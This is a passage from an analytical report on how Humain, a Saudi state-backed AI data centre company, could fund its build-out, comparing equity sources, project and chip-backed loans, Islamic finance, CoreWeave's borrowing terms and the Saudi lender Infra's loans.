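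The fund might combine debt and equity, so it is unclear how much of the $2.5 billion would be borrowed. The total is close to the $2.34 billion price of the MIS buildings, which suggests that the fund is meant to cover their full cost, including borrowing. In that case the equity might be only about $750 million, or 30%. The fund could instead provide most of the equity for fully equipped data centres, since 250 MW with chips would cost $9.5 billion at Epoch AI's price, and 30% of that is $2.85 billion. The first explanation fits the reported mix of debt and equity better.

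Lenders to the data centres would look closely at any borrowing by the fund itself. If the fund borrowed $300 million and put it into a project as equity, the project's lenders would still get paid first, but the fund would need dividends to pay its own interest. If the project ran into trouble, the fund would have less money to help and more reason to demand a payout.

Bloomberg's sources expected regulatory approval to take two to three months, which would have put it between early November and early December. No approval or first investor seems to have been announced by then. A short delay would not be surprising, but the timing is awkward because on 24 November, Xinhua reported, the Saudi-led coalition fighting the Houthis in Yemen said an attack had hit a tower in Riyadh's financial district. Such attacks threaten equity investors more than lenders, because insurance money would normally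 repay the debt first.

AirTrunk, an Australian company that builds and runs large data centres, could bring experience as well as money. Its owners are the American investment firm Blackstone and the Canada Pension Plan Investment Board. In October 2025 AirTrunk and Humain announced a partnership to finance, develop and operate data centres across Saudi Arabia, with an initial investment of about $3 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Blackstone, Riyadh’s Humain Ink $3 Billion Data Center Deal* (2025). Amin said the partnership would probably grow and might later include BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager.

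The $3 billion would pay for about 300 MW of buildings. If that is the buildings' total cost and lenders cover 70%, the partners would have to contribute only $900 million between them. The deal would still be valuable to Humain, because lenders are more comfortable with an operator that has built many data centres, and because a private company risking its own money is better evidence of demand than another state shareholder.

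But there is little sign of progress. Middle East AI News's list of partners with new Humain sites under way in September 2026 included DataVolt, the Saudi data centre company center3 and Together AI, but not AirTrunk. The list may have been incomplete. Even so, a lender should not count AirTrunk's $3 billion as equity until the company commits to a site and a sum.

### The planned share listing

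In October 2025 Amin said that Humain aimed to list its shares in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029. The following September he advertised on LinkedIn for people to prepare the initial public offering (IPO), but he did not update the timetable or say how much Humain would try to raise, according to Al-Eqtisadiah. Even an on-time listing will come too late to provide the equity for a package that Humain started seeking in 2026. The proceeds could pay for later phases or repay earlier loans.

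Kurt Davis Jr of Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock that the difficulty was "sequencing", because Humain would be selling shares to the public in mid-construction, with most of its spending still ahead. If it had 1 GW running in 2029 and still wanted to reach 3 GW, the remaining 2 GW would cost $76 billion at Epoch AI's price, and new shareholders would have to expect further share sales that shrink their stakes. They would also have to value buildings that have no tenants yet. Humain could wait until more rent was coming in and sell shares at a better price, but it would have to find the money for construction elsewhere.

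A company can list while it is still spending heavily on data centres. CoreWeave did so in March 2025, but it had large contracts with Microsoft to show investors. Humain would need similar contracts.

Davis also gave the main argument for listing anyway. It would provide permanent capital and audited disclosure, and with them "a public credit story that lowers the cost of the debt". Lenders charge more when they cannot tell how a borrower is doing. If better information cut the interest rate on $5.33 billion of loans by half a percentage point, Humain would save about $27 million a year.

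The argument is right about disclosure but weaker on the need for a listing. Banks can already ask for audited accounts in private, and Humain could publish its accounts without selling shares. Disclosure would help more with bond investors, who rely more on public information. A New York listing would also force Humain to disclose its dealings with related companies. Investors could then see what Aramco pays for computing and whether the terms with Together AI, in which Aramco's venture arm has invested, look like those of a normal business deal.

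Hancock notes that companies listed in two countries have typically faced higher compliance costs and heavier reporting duties. The Saudi market has also been difficult during the war with Iran. In June 2026 Mutlaq Al Ghowairi Contracting postponed the sale of a 30% stake that could have raised up to $800 million. Conditions may be quite different by 2029, but if even an established contractor has to wait, Humain should not plan its construction around a particular listing date.

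### G42's search for outside capital

G42, backed by the Abu Dhabi sovereign fund Mubadala, is also looking for outside money, Hancock reported, citing Bloomberg. If it sells a majority stake to American companies, it will give up control. Humain, by contrast, has sold 49% to another Saudi state company.

Humain's approach was probably easier, since PIF and Aramco answer to the same government, although the deal still took a year to close. But the deal does not show whether a private investor would buy Humain's shares, or at what price. An American buyer of G42 would have to put a price on a similar company, and might bring its own demand for computing.

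The two companies are also competing for some of the same investors, and G42 has more to offer them, with OpenAI as a customer and easier access to American chips. If G42 sells at a good price, Humain can cite the sale as evidence that Gulf data centres are worth owning, but if G42 cannot find a buyer, Humain will have a harder time selling stakes in Riyadh.

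## Choosing the form of debt and how much to borrow

By early December 2026 Humain had not said what kind of debt it wanted. The choice matters more for chips than for buildings. On plausible terms, the loan for the chips in a 100 MW data centre would be three times as large as the loan for its buildings, but its yearly payments would be seven times as large, because lenders want their money back before the chips go out of date.

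### Three ways to borrow

The simplest form is a corporate loan, which Humain would take out itself and repay from whatever it earns. In project finance, a project company owns one data centre and repays the loan from that site's rent, and the lenders have little or no claim on Humain. Lending secured on chips works much the same way, except that the borrowing company owns chips and the contracts to rent them to customers.

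| | Corporate loan | Project finance | Loan secured on chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who repays | Humain, from all its income | The project company, from one site's rent | A separate company, from the chips' rental income |
| Security | Often none | The site, its contracts and bank accounts, and the project company's shares | The chips, their rental contracts and the account that receives the rent |
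| On default | Lenders claim against Humain alongside its other creditors | Lenders take over the site or sell it | Lenders collect the rent, find new customers or sell the chips |
| What lenders study most | Humain's accounts and its owners | The lease and the tenant | The customer, and what the chips could earn later |

Suppose a data centre cost $1 billion, of which Humain borrowed $700 million. The tenant leaves early on, and the lenders can sell the site for only $600 million. With a corporate loan, Humain must repay the remaining $100 million from elsewhere, perhaps by selling some of its SpaceX shares. With project finance, the lenders bear that loss. Humain loses the $300 million it put in, but the lenders can't claim its other sites.

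*Keep the “Infra” in AI Infra* (2026), a note by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, describes similar types of financing but argues that the labels matter less than who bears each risk. *AI Compute Infrastructure*, a report by the American credit rating agency KBRA, says the same chips can support any of the three, because the form depends mainly on where the repayment comes from. For example, a chip loan that PIF guaranteed in full would in practice be a loan to PIF.

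Humain may not yet be able to choose its form of debt. According to *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026), lenders to companies that rent out GPUs want either a long customer contract or a guarantee from a highly rated hyperscaler. The three write for SemiAnalysis, which sells data and advice to such lenders, so it gains if the market grows but also sees the loan terms first-hand. Humain has no publicly known binding contract, so a corporate loan that relies on its owners may be the only large loan it could get quickly.

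Humain could also sign a loan now and draw it as customers sign contracts. In February 2026 the Australian company Firmus agreed a $10 billion facility with funds led by Blackstone. It can draw the money against signed long-term contracts with hyperscalers and other strong customers, according to Milbank (2026), the law firm that advised it. A similar arrangement would let Humain announce a package of 20 billion riyals before it had found most of its tenants, although it could not draw the money until they signed.

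### Guarantees and the right to step in

A guarantee lets a lender rely on a party richer than the borrower. If PIF or Aramco guaranteed all the debt, Humain could borrow at close to its owners' rates, but the owners would keep the risk that PIF wants outsiders to share.

A completion guarantee is narrower. The owners promise to finish the building and pay any extra cost, and the promise ends once the site has passed its tests and the tenant is paying rent. This would suit Humain because many of its risks come before opening, such as a late grid connection or a builder that runs out of cash, and state-owned shareholders can do more about them than a bank can.

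The chipmaker can also provide a guarantee. According to Nishball and colleagues, Nvidia has begun to offer "backstops", which typically last six years. Nvidia promises to rent the chips at an agreed price if nobody else will, and in return it takes part of any rent above that price. In their example, a company rents out GB300 chips for $6.75 an hour in the first year, when Nvidia's guaranteed price is $3.68. If Nvidia takes 40% of the $3.07 difference, it receives $1.23 and the company keeps $5.52. The guaranteed price averages only $2.36 over the six years. If the company earned only that, it would make little or no profit but could still pay its lenders.

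There is no public sign that Nvidia has offered Humain a backstop, and one may now be harder to get. In November 2026 Nvidia tightened its conditions for supporting cloud companies, according to IT之家's *AI算力狂欢遇冷？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report in The Verge.

Project lenders also need a way to keep the site running if the project company fails. Before lending, they sign a direct agreement with the tenant, the operator and the main contractors. If the project company breaks the lease, the tenant has to warn the lenders before cancelling and give them time to fix the breach. The lenders can pay what the project company owes, or step in and run the project through a company they appoint. If the operator is at fault, they can replace it. Once the site is working again, the lenders hand it back or sell it with the lease still in force.

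Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner expects these rights to be central to AI deals and says a new operator would need access to the software and data. In Riyadh, the new operator would also have to satisfy American export rules. AirTrunk or center3 could probably run the buildings, but managing thousands of GPUs takes different skills. A lender would be wise to agree with Humain on a replacement operator before signing.

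Citi and JPMorgan have already added terms on American chip exports to a loan for Bridge Data Centres, which the investment firm Bain owns (Dina, 2026, *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan*). Humain should expect similar clauses, which could let lenders stop paying out or demand early repayment if Humain broke the conditions of a chip licence.

### Islamic loans and bonds

Islamic law forbids interest, and some Saudi banks lend only in ways it permits. In a murabaha, the bank buys an asset or commodity and resells it to the client at a markup, which replaces interest. The client pays over time. A client that needs cash usually buys metal from the bank on credit and sells it straight away. To provide $700 million for 15 years at the equivalent of 7%, the bank would sell the client $700 million of metal for about $1.15 billion, payable in 15 yearly instalments of $77 million,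 the same as on an ordinary loan at that rate.

Sukuk are Islamic bonds. In one common type, Humain would sell a data centre to a specially created company, which would pay with investors' money and lease the building back to Humain. Investors would receive the rent in place of interest, and at the end Humain would buy the building back at the original price. Despite the sale, most sukuk do not let investors seize the building and sell it. They can only demand that the borrower pay the agreed repurchase price, so their position is much like that of holders of an unsecured bond. A minority of sukuk give investors real ownership, and these are closer to project finance.

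Either contract can therefore replace a corporate loan or project finance, and a lender would ask the same questions about the tenants. One difference is that a murabaha fixes the full price on the day of the sale, so a bank that wants a floating rate has to repeat the sale every few months.

If a sukuk company or a bank became the legal owner of Humain's GPUs, American officials might have to approve the new owner. A murabaha based on metal would avoid that problem because the bank would never own the chips.

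### Repayments on a 100 MW site

Loans to projects often have roughly level payments, like a home mortgage. The formula for the yearly payment is:

D·r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

D is the amount borrowed, r is the yearly interest rate and n is the number of years. Lenders then work out the debt service cover ratio, the cash available in a period divided by the interest and principal due then. At a ratio of 1.3, the borrower has $130 in cash for every $100 due. Lenders also limit gearing, the share of a project's cost that the borrower pays for with debt.

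The table applies the formula to a 100 MW site. All the inputs are assumptions. The building cost is close to what Humain is paying MIS, and the chip cost is between the figures from Epoch AI and Foxconn.

| | Buildings | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $1 billion | $3 billion |
| Gearing | 70% | 70% |
| Loan | $700 million | $2.1 billion |
| Interest rate | 7% | 9% |
| Length of loan | 15 years | 5 years |
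| Yearly payment | $77 million | $540 million |
| Required cover ratio | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Cash needed each year | $100 million | $756 million |

The site would need to earn $856 million a year after running costs, 88% of it to pay for the chips. 100 MW would run about 43,000 Blackwell chips at 2.3 kilowatts each, so each chip would have to earn about $2.25 an hour after running costs if it were never idle. In July 2026 Nishball and colleagues put the price of a six-year contract for GB300s, which are Blackwell chips, at about $4.00 an hour. At that price, a fully rented site would have a comfortable margin.

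The margin could disappear quickly. If the cash from the chips fell by half, to $378 million, the cover ratio would drop to 0.7 and the borrower would be $162 million short each year. A smaller fall in rents would be enough to cause this, because electricity and staff cost about the same whatever customers pay.

If one company had borrowed for both the buildings and the chips, it would then have $478 million to meet payments of $617 million, so the trouble with the chips would also hurt the buildings' lenders. Using separate borrowers would protect those lenders only if the buildings had a tenant that could still pay. If Humain's own cloud business owned the chips and rented the buildings, a fall in chip rents would threaten both loans.

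The deal with Together AI carries this risk. If Humain received half of Together AI's revenue, which would be $1 billion a year for 100 MW if Together AI met its forecast, it could pay its lenders and the electricity bill as long as Together AI earned at least two-thirds of that forecast.

Lenders use the same arithmetic in reverse to decide how much to lend. They divide the cash they expect by the ratio they want to get the largest payment they will accept, then work out the loan that payment would repay. If they accepted a ratio of 1.3 for the chips, $756 million of cash would support a loan of $2.26 billion, or 75% of the cost. If they counted on only half of that cash, they would lend $1.13 billion, and Humain's owners would have to provide almost $1.9 billion.

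With the mix of debt in the table, $5.33 billion of loans would finance about 190 MW. Humain would owe nearly $1.2 billion a year for the first five years, so in a little over two years it would pay its lenders as much as Aramco is investing in the company.

### What CoreWeave paid to borrow

CoreWeave's loan of March 2026 is a useful comparison because it closed and its main terms are public. The company borrowed up to $8.5 billion against its chips and a contract with Meta. Meta's contracts with CoreWeave were worth at least $19 billion, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026). Converge Digest reported that the loan is non-recourse, which means lenders can generally claim the chips and the rental income but not CoreWeave's other assets.

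CoreWeave can draw about $7.5 billion at first and the rest once the equipment is running steadily, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Lands $8.5 Billion GPU-Backed Financing in Latest AI Deal* (2026). Part of the loan has a fixed rate of about 5.9%, and the rest floats at 2.25 percentage points over SOFR, the benchmark that replaced Libor for dollar loans. The loan matures in March 2032. If CoreWeave drew the full $8.5 billion at once and repaid it in six equal instalments at 5.9%, it would pay about $10.3 billion in total. Revenue from the Meta contracts would be about 1.8 times that amount, before running costs.

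Moody's rated the debt A3, making it the first chip-backed loan with an investment-grade rating, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). Morgan Stanley and the Japanese bank MUFG designed the deal, and Goldman Sachs was among the other banks involved, so it has recent experience of the kind of borrowing Humain might need.

Meta's credit explains most of the 5.9% rate. Nishball and colleagues note that the rate was only about 0.9 percentage points above the yield on Meta's own five-year bonds, while CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yielded about 10%. They read the 0.9 points as the charge for the risk that CoreWeave would fail to deliver.

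CoreWeave has had to pay more when its customer contracts were weaker. CoreWeave says it borrowed $3.1 billion at 4.5 percentage points over SOFR to buy equipment for two large customers without investment-grade ratings. Its $2.6 billion loan of August 2026, which outlasts the customer contracts that back it, cost 5.5 points over SOFR, plus 0.5% a year on money not yet drawn, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026).

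The next table uses these rates in the formula instead of the assumed 9%, for the same five-year, $2.1 billion chip loan. It uses a SOFR of 3.7%, the level implied by the estimates from Nishball and colleagues.

| Basis of the rate | Interest rate | Yearly payment | Cash needed at a ratio of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with Meta | 5.9% | $497 million | $646 million |
| Large customers below investment grade | 8.2% | $529 million | $687 million |
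| Contracts shorter than the loan | 9.2% | $543 million | $705 million |
| Unsecured CoreWeave bond | 10% | $554 million | $720 million |

An interest rate of 9% looks about right for debt on Humain's chips. A firm contract with AWS could bring the rate well below that, but most of the customers Humain has announced are less creditworthy than Meta, and Riyadh has a war risk that CoreWeave's American sites do not. Nishball and colleagues say banks want a cover ratio of at least 1.3 when Nvidia guarantees the rent, which usually lets them lend 70% to 80% of the equipment's value. A ratio of 1.4 is reasonable for a borrower without such a guarantee.

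The interest rate has little effect on the payment. Moving from 5.9% to 10% adds only 11%, because most of each payment on a five-year loan is principal. Extending the 9% loan from five years to seven would cut the payment by 23%. Humain therefore has a strong reason to ask for longer loans, and its lenders have to decide how long the chips will generate revenue.

There is less evidence on buildings. In May 2026 Digital Edge and B.Grimm Power signed an $880 million loan for a 100 MW campus near Bangkok, according to Bloomberg's *Thai Data Center Project Gets Record $880 Million Loan* (2026). Banks will therefore lend more than $700 million for a site of this size outside the richest markets. The loan's interest rate does not seem to be public.

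Humain may find borrowing harder than these companies did. By September 2026 the Federal Reserve had raised American interest rates and investors expected another increase, according to The Information's *Are GPU Loans Safe From Rising Rates?*. Saudi rates tend to follow American rates because the riyal is pegged to the dollar. If both loans in the example had floating rates, an increase of one percentage point would add $28 million in interest in the first year. Some banks also became reluctant to fund more AI deals after technology shares fell, even deals with guarantees from the biggest technology companies, according to Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026).

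### How fast chips lose value

If Humain could borrow for its chips over 15 years at 9%, the yearly payment would fall from $540 million to about $260 million. After five years, however, it would still owe almost $1.7 billion, and Nvidia would probably have released several better generations of chip. The lender would then be relying on income from old chips to cover another ten years of payments.

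Even a five-year loan is safe only if the chips lose value slowly enough. If the $3 billion of chips lost 30% of their value each year, they would be worth $1.47 billion after two years, slightly more than the $1.37 billion Humain would still owe. If they lost 40% a year, they would be worth $1.08 billion, and selling them would leave the lenders nearly $300 million short.

According to KBRA's *AI Compute Financings*, a well-placed data centre with access to scarce power can stay valuable for decades, whereas chips can keep working for years after they stop being competitive. KBRA therefore distinguishes a chip's useful life, which is how long it works, from its economic life, which is how long customers will pay an attractive price for it. When the first contract ends, the customer might extend it, another customer might take over, or the owner might have to replace the chips (KBRA, 2026).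 The outcome depends partly on how much computing the chips deliver for the power they use and how easily customers can switch.

In CoreWeave's August loan, lenders took on much of this re-leasing risk. With level payments, CoreWeave would still owe about 45% of the loan, or $1.2 billion, after three years, when the average customer contract ends. Kirkland (2026), a law firm that advised CoreWeave, presents the longer loan as a sign of lenders' confidence in demand for GPUs. The higher interest rate suggests that lenders were also charging for the risk that demand would fall short, though market conditions had also changed since March.

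So far, older chips have held their value better than many people expected. The price of renting Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Some customers renewed at the price they had agreed two or three years earlier. In October 2026 an index of actual rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The indices use different methods, so the increase from $2.35 to $2.74 is only a rough guide.

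Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that demand for cheap, downloadable (open-weight) AI models can prolong the economic life of older GPUs. Ornn sells data on computing prices, but its argument fits what happened to H100 rents.

Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy are more sceptical. In *AI Chip Lifespans*, they argue that old chips will find buyers, but at prices too low to justify assuming the chips last five or six years. The companies with the power and cooling to use second-hand chips are largely the ones that would be selling them. The researchers also expected H100s to become uneconomic in data centres short of power once Nvidia's Blackwell chips were widely available. Rents in 2026 count against that forecast, but the point about buyers still matters because a lender would be most likely to repossess chips in a downturn, when other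 owners would be selling too.

High rents during a shortage are also weak evidence of what rents will be in 2032, when a five-year loan signed in 2027 would end. By late November 2026 people in the market were already nervous about falling GPU rents, according to 이 (2026), in *[GAM] AI 연산시장, GPU 임대료 하락에 '긴장'...수급 변화 경계*. Even Nishball and colleagues, who are optimistic about demand, assume that the rent on a new chip falls as it ages. Five years therefore looks close to the longest safe term for Humain's chip loans, and three would be safer if its customers sign only three-year contracts. Repaying $2.1 billion over three years at 9% would take about $830 million a year, so Humain would probably have to borrow less.

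### Nvidia's $500 billion financing agreements

Goldman Sachs, Humain's adviser, is also part of a much larger plan to finance chips. On 10 August 2026 Nvidia announced agreements with Goldman Sachs, Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield and KKR to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI computing (NVIDIA, 2026). The agreements are memorandums of understanding, and the parties still had to negotiate final contracts. Some of the $500 billion may not be additional money. *Nvidia taps Wall Street for $500 billion funding commitment* (Brush, King and Gillespie, 2026) reported that executives indicated many deals already under way could count towards the total.

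A person familiar with the plan told Brush and colleagues that specially created companies would borrow against computing equipment and lease the computing to Nvidia's customers. These companies could raise tens of billions of dollars at a time through private deals and bonds. Goldman, the only bank in the group, wants to lead the sale of the public bonds, and its asset-management arm would also earn returns from the debt.

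Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company might support up to 25% of a deal. *Nvidia found a new way to keep the AI boom funded* (Roytburg, 2026) describes this support as protection for lenders if the chips turn out to be worth much less than expected. Nvidia has since announced that Huang has resigned.

Critics call Nvidia's deals circular because the company helps customers pay for its chips, which can make demand look stronger than it is. Felix Wang of the research firm Hedgeye told Brush and colleagues that the plan made Nvidia's product cheaper "without really cutting GPU prices" and left future demand more exposed to credit conditions. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, called Nvidia's support "in a certain sense, a price cut".

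Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley replied that outside investors would provide most of the money and that Nvidia's part would be limited, Roytburg reported. Vivek Arya of Bank of America added that GPUs are unusually suitable for lending because they can move between operators and Nvidia's software can extend their useful lives.

Moore is right that the plan is less circular than one in which Nvidia lends its customers the whole price. But outside money does not prove that customers would want as many chips without Nvidia's support, and investors may check a deal less carefully if Nvidia bears some of the loss. Morgan Stanley also has an interest in this kind of lending, as it helped to lead CoreWeave's loan. Banks and investors seem unconvinced about the collateral, since they put a lower value on the chips than Nvidia does, according to Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the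 AI boom gets* (2026). Thompson worries more that much of the money would come from insurers and pension funds, which invest partly for safety.

No public source connects these agreements with Humain's package. Goldman advises Humain, which buys Nvidia's chips, so leasing chips from one of the new companies would be an obvious option. Humain would then owe rent instead of needing its own loan for the chips, but investors would still worry about export controls and about who would use the chips. Goldman could earn more from such a deal than from an ordinary bank loan, so Humain should ask another bank to check the price.

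### Debt for buildings, chips and power lines

Project finance suits the buildings best if a strong tenant signs a take-or-pay lease at least as long as the loan. PIF and Aramco could guarantee completion and let the guarantee lapse once rent started to arrive. Humain might not find a bank willing to lend for the full 15 years. If it repaid a $700 million loan on a 15-year schedule but the loan came due after seven, it would still owe about $460 million and would have to refinance. KBRA says refinancing risk has become more prominent in data centre lending, and that the length of lease remaining after the loan ends has become more important.

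For chips, a separate company should borrow against specific rental contracts and repay the debt before those contracts end. Humain would be safest if hyperscalers brought their own chips, which would remove the largest payment in the example. The 20 MW of chips that Humain is keeping for its cloud business are harder to finance through a separate company because their contracts are shorter. Humain would probably have to fund them with equity or a corporate loan, and a fall in rents would then hurt the whole company.

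Power lines and substations need long loans, but they make poor collateral. A lender could not move a substation from Al Sa'ad and sell it, and the equipment earns no rent until data centres use it. One connection may also serve several buildings with different owners and tenants, so it is hard to put in a single project company. The better choice is a long corporate loan to Humain, with support from its owners and no repayments until the first sites open. A state lender such as Infra is well placed to provide it, because the grid would still be useful to the kingdom if Humain's first tenants left.

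## Finding lenders and tracking what has been signed

By early December 2026 Humain had signed two loans, both from Infra, the Saudi state infrastructure lender, worth up to 2.5 billion riyals ($667 million) in total. That is an eighth of the 20 billion that Maccioni's sources mentioned. No commercial lender had publicly agreed to lend to Humain, and nobody had reported that the package Goldman Sachs is advising on had been signed. Saudi banks could probably lend 20 billion riyals if PIF or Aramco backed the debt. Foreign lenders had become harder to persuade since AI shares fell in the autumn.

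### Infra's framework of January 2026

The Saudi government set Infra up with 200 billion riyals of capital, so the whole Goldman package would equal only a tenth of that. Its chief executive, Esmail Alsallom, says it lends where commercial finance alone is not enough because a project is very large, takes a long time to pay back or carries unusual risks. In an interview with Asharq Al-Awsat that GulfBase (2026) republished, he added that AI data centres often need money before they meet the conditions of traditional financing. This suggests that banks were not yet ready to lend to Humain on their own, although a state loan may simply have been cheaper.

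Infra had financed data centres before. Ismail (2025) reports in *Saudi Infrastructure Fund, anb finance SAR 1.32 bn 4 data centers* that Infra agreed with Arab National Bank in February 2025 to fund four small ones in Riyadh and Dammam for the Saudi company Alfanar Projects. They have a combined capacity of 19.2 MW and cost 1.32 billion riyals. A similar split between a state lender and a commercial bank would suit Humain.

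Infra and Humain announced their framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. It set out non-binding terms for up to $1.2 billion (4.5 billion riyals) to develop up to 250 MW of data centres, according to Infra (2026). The two also agreed to explore an investment platform that would group data centres so that large Saudi and foreign investors could buy into them.

Coverage of the agreement had the same fault as the May headlines about Goldman Sachs. The headline of Arab News' *PIF-backed Humain secures up to $1.2bn to expand AI infrastructure* (2026) makes the money sound certain, although the article's second paragraph correctly describes the agreement as non-binding.

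Even if provided in full, the framework's $1.2 billion would have left others to finance most of the cost of the 250 MW. It comes to $4.8 million per megawatt, about half of what Humain pays for the building alone and an eighth of Epoch AI's figure for a data centre with chips.

### The two loans of November 2026

Humain and Infra signed the loans in Riyadh on 8 November and announced them the next day. The first, of up to 1.1 billion riyals ($293 million), pays for about 25 MW of GPUs and their installation. The second, of up to 1.4 billion riyals ($373 million), pays for substations, transmission lines and grid connections that could serve up to 1 GW of data centres. They are the first loans under Infra's AI Data Center Financing Program, according to CairoScene's *Saudi Arabia's Infra & HUMAIN Sign $667 Million AI Financing Deals* (2026).

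Infra's two loans so far cover only the equipment inside the buildings and the cables that reach them. The framework was for 250 MW of data centres, and MIS is building 250 MW for Humain at a cost of about 8.8 billion riyals. Humain still has to finance the buildings with Aramco's cash, the planned BSF Capital fund or bank loans.

The loans use 56% of the framework. Humain and Infra have not disclosed whether the other 2 billion riyals is still available. If Infra lent all of it for buildings, the money would pay for a little over 50 MW.

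The power loan looks cheap if Humain builds the full 1 GW. It would come to about $373,000 per megawatt, less than 4% of a building's cost per megawatt. But Humain has to repay the loan however many data centres it builds. If it stopped at 250 MW, the connections would cost about $1.5 million per megawatt.

Humain and Infra have not disclosed the interest rate, the length of either loan or how much Humain has drawn, according to Nexithon Technologies. Infra has not published the collateral terms either. The rate and length could make a large difference to Humain's yearly payments. If Humain drew all 1.1 billion riyals for chips and repaid it over five years at 9%, it would pay about 283 million riyals a year. Over ten years at 4%, it would pay about 136 million a year, though the chips might be obsolete before the loan ended.

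Other lenders would need to see the contracts. If Infra has first claim on the chips or substations, a bank that lends later has to accept a lower-ranking claim or persuade Infra to share its own. Nexithon Technologies argues that Infra is relying on Humain's owners rather than on a signed tenant. That is plausible, since Aramco had bought its stake a week earlier, but it is hard to check without the loan documents.

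The signing is also weak evidence of what a private bank would do, because one state body was lending to a company controlled by another. Infra's chairman, Faisal Alibrahim, is the Saudi economy minister, and he attended the signing with PIF's governor, according to Arab News. The deal does show that the two sides could turn a framework into binding contracts, which took nine and a half months.

### What Infra requires from borrowers

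Nexithon Technologies lists the main conditions in Infra's published criteria:

- The project has at least 10 MW of computing capacity and is in a designated AI data centre hub.
- Any telecoms company can connect it to the national fibre network and international subsea cables.
- The building meets the Tier III standard or better, which means that staff can maintain the power and cooling systems without shutting down the computers.
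- The whole site draws no more than 1.4 times the power its computers use. This is a target that the borrower must make its best effort to reach.
- By financial close, customers have contracted for at least 50% of the capacity or are in advanced negotiations for it.

The last condition is the hardest for Humain to meet, but it does not require a signed tenant. Infra could in principle lend to a data centre whose customers are all still in "advanced negotiation" and could withdraw. Alvarez & Marsal's *Financing Saudi Arabia's Data Center Build-Out* (2026) advises developers to sign one strong customer for 60% to 80% of the opening capacity, for at least seven years, before they approach lenders.

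For the 25 MW of chips, Infra's rule would require customers for 12.5 MW, which Humain could meet with part of one modest contract. For the full 2 GW, Humain would need customers for 1 GW. Its announced deals near Riyadh total 850 MW, so they would fall short even if Infra accepted them all as advanced negotiations. For a first phase of 350 MW, Humain would need customers for 175 MW, and its deals with Together AI, AWS and the unnamed American customer could cover that if it turned them into contracts.

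It is unclear how Infra applied the rule to the power loan, because a substation for several future buildings has no tenants of its own. Infra may have made an exception or treated the grid works as a separate kind of project.

Private developers, including Humain's competitors, can apply for money from the same programme. MCIT tells investors that Infra will assess a request within four months of receiving all the information it needs, and that repayment schedules can be flexible. Its catalogue does not mention a minimum share of contracted capacity.

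### Whether Saudi banks could carry 20 billion riyals

Saudi banks had lent about 3.4 trillion riyals to the private sector by early 2026, according to Alvarez & Marsal. A 20 billion riyal loan to Humain would add 0.6% to that. If total lending grew by 8% in a year, it would rise by 272 billion riyals, and Humain's loan would make up about 7% of the increase. Humain would also draw the money over several years, as its builders billed it.

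The closest precedent is a loan for the King Abdullah Financial District, a business district in Riyadh that PIF also owns. In June 2026 its development company closed a 15-year, 12 billion riyal murabaha with ten banks, according to MEED's *KAFD secures SR12bn of debt to fund future development* (2026). Seven of the banks were Saudi and three were from elsewhere in the region, according to Zawya's *KAFD DMC secures SAR 12bln facility as further development marches ahead*.

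This is good evidence that local banks will lend a PIF company more than half of what Humain wants, for as long as a data centre building would need, even a few months after the war with Iran began. The banks put in an average of 1.2 billion riyals each. At that rate Humain would need about 17 banks, but Saudi Arabia has only about ten listed commercial banks. The Saudi banks would each have to lend more or bring in more foreign banks.

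However, the financial district is safer collateral than an AI data centre. Its offices can be let to many kinds of tenant and will still be useful in 15 years, while a data centre may depend on one customer and its chips may be out of date in five. Ten banks' willingness to finance the district is therefore stronger evidence that they would lend against Humain's buildings than that they would lend against its GPUs.

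Banks with large loan books may also have little cash to spare. In 2025, Saudi banks were already lending more than they held in customer deposits and had to borrow the difference from investors, often in dollars. Alinma Bank, for example, sold dollar debt in May 2026. A bank that has to raise the money first will pass on the cost, so Humain may find enough willing lenders but pay a higher rate than it expected.

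Humain also has to compete with other borrowers. Alvarez & Marsal estimates that $100 billion to $150 billion of Saudi development projects are seeking loans from the same banks. That is 11% to 17% of those banks' existing loans, compared with 0.6% for Humain. The Saudi government is also borrowing to cover its budget deficit, probably in part from local banks.

Regulators also restrict how much a bank can lend to one borrower and its connected companies, and banks set their own concentration limits. A bank that has already lent to PIF, the financial district and several other PIF companies may be able to lend little to Humain, even if it likes the project.

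Some banks may already be exposed to Humain. The developer DataVolt expected to close a financing for a 44 MW data centre in the east of Riyadh after Humain agreed to rent 36 MW of it. Alvarez & Marsal puts the deal at about $500 million and expects banks to fund around three-quarters of the project's cost. The firm calls it proof that finance follows once a strong customer has signed. The deal suggests that banks trust Humain to pay its rent, but that rent also adds to what Humain owes each year. Humain's own lenders will want to know who will use the 36 MW.

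The answer also depends on how much of the programme the banks would have to finance. The table assumes that lenders cover 70% of the cost.

| What the loans would pay for | Debt | Share of Saudi banks' private-sector loans |
|---|---|---|
| Reported minimum, if all of it is debt | 20 billion riyals | 0.6% |
| Buildings for 2 GW | 53 billion riyals | 1.5% |
| 2 GW with chips, at Epoch AI's price | 200 billion riyals | 5.9% |
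| The kingdom's 3 GW goal, at MCIT's price | 341 billion riyals | 10% |

The last row uses MCIT's figure of $130 billion for 3 GW by 2030. That is about $43 million per megawatt, so it must include chips. Alvarez & Marsal's estimate of up to $32 billion of debt for a similar amount of capacity covers only the buildings and their equipment. The firm concludes that "capital is not the constraint", which is reasonable for buildings but much less so once chips are included.

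Saudi banks could therefore finance a first package of 20 billion riyals. They could do this most comfortably through a murabaha for the buildings, guaranteed by PIF or Aramco, although the owners would then keep the risk. It would be unwise for the banks to finance the full 2 GW, including chips, on their own.

### International banks after the fall in AI shares

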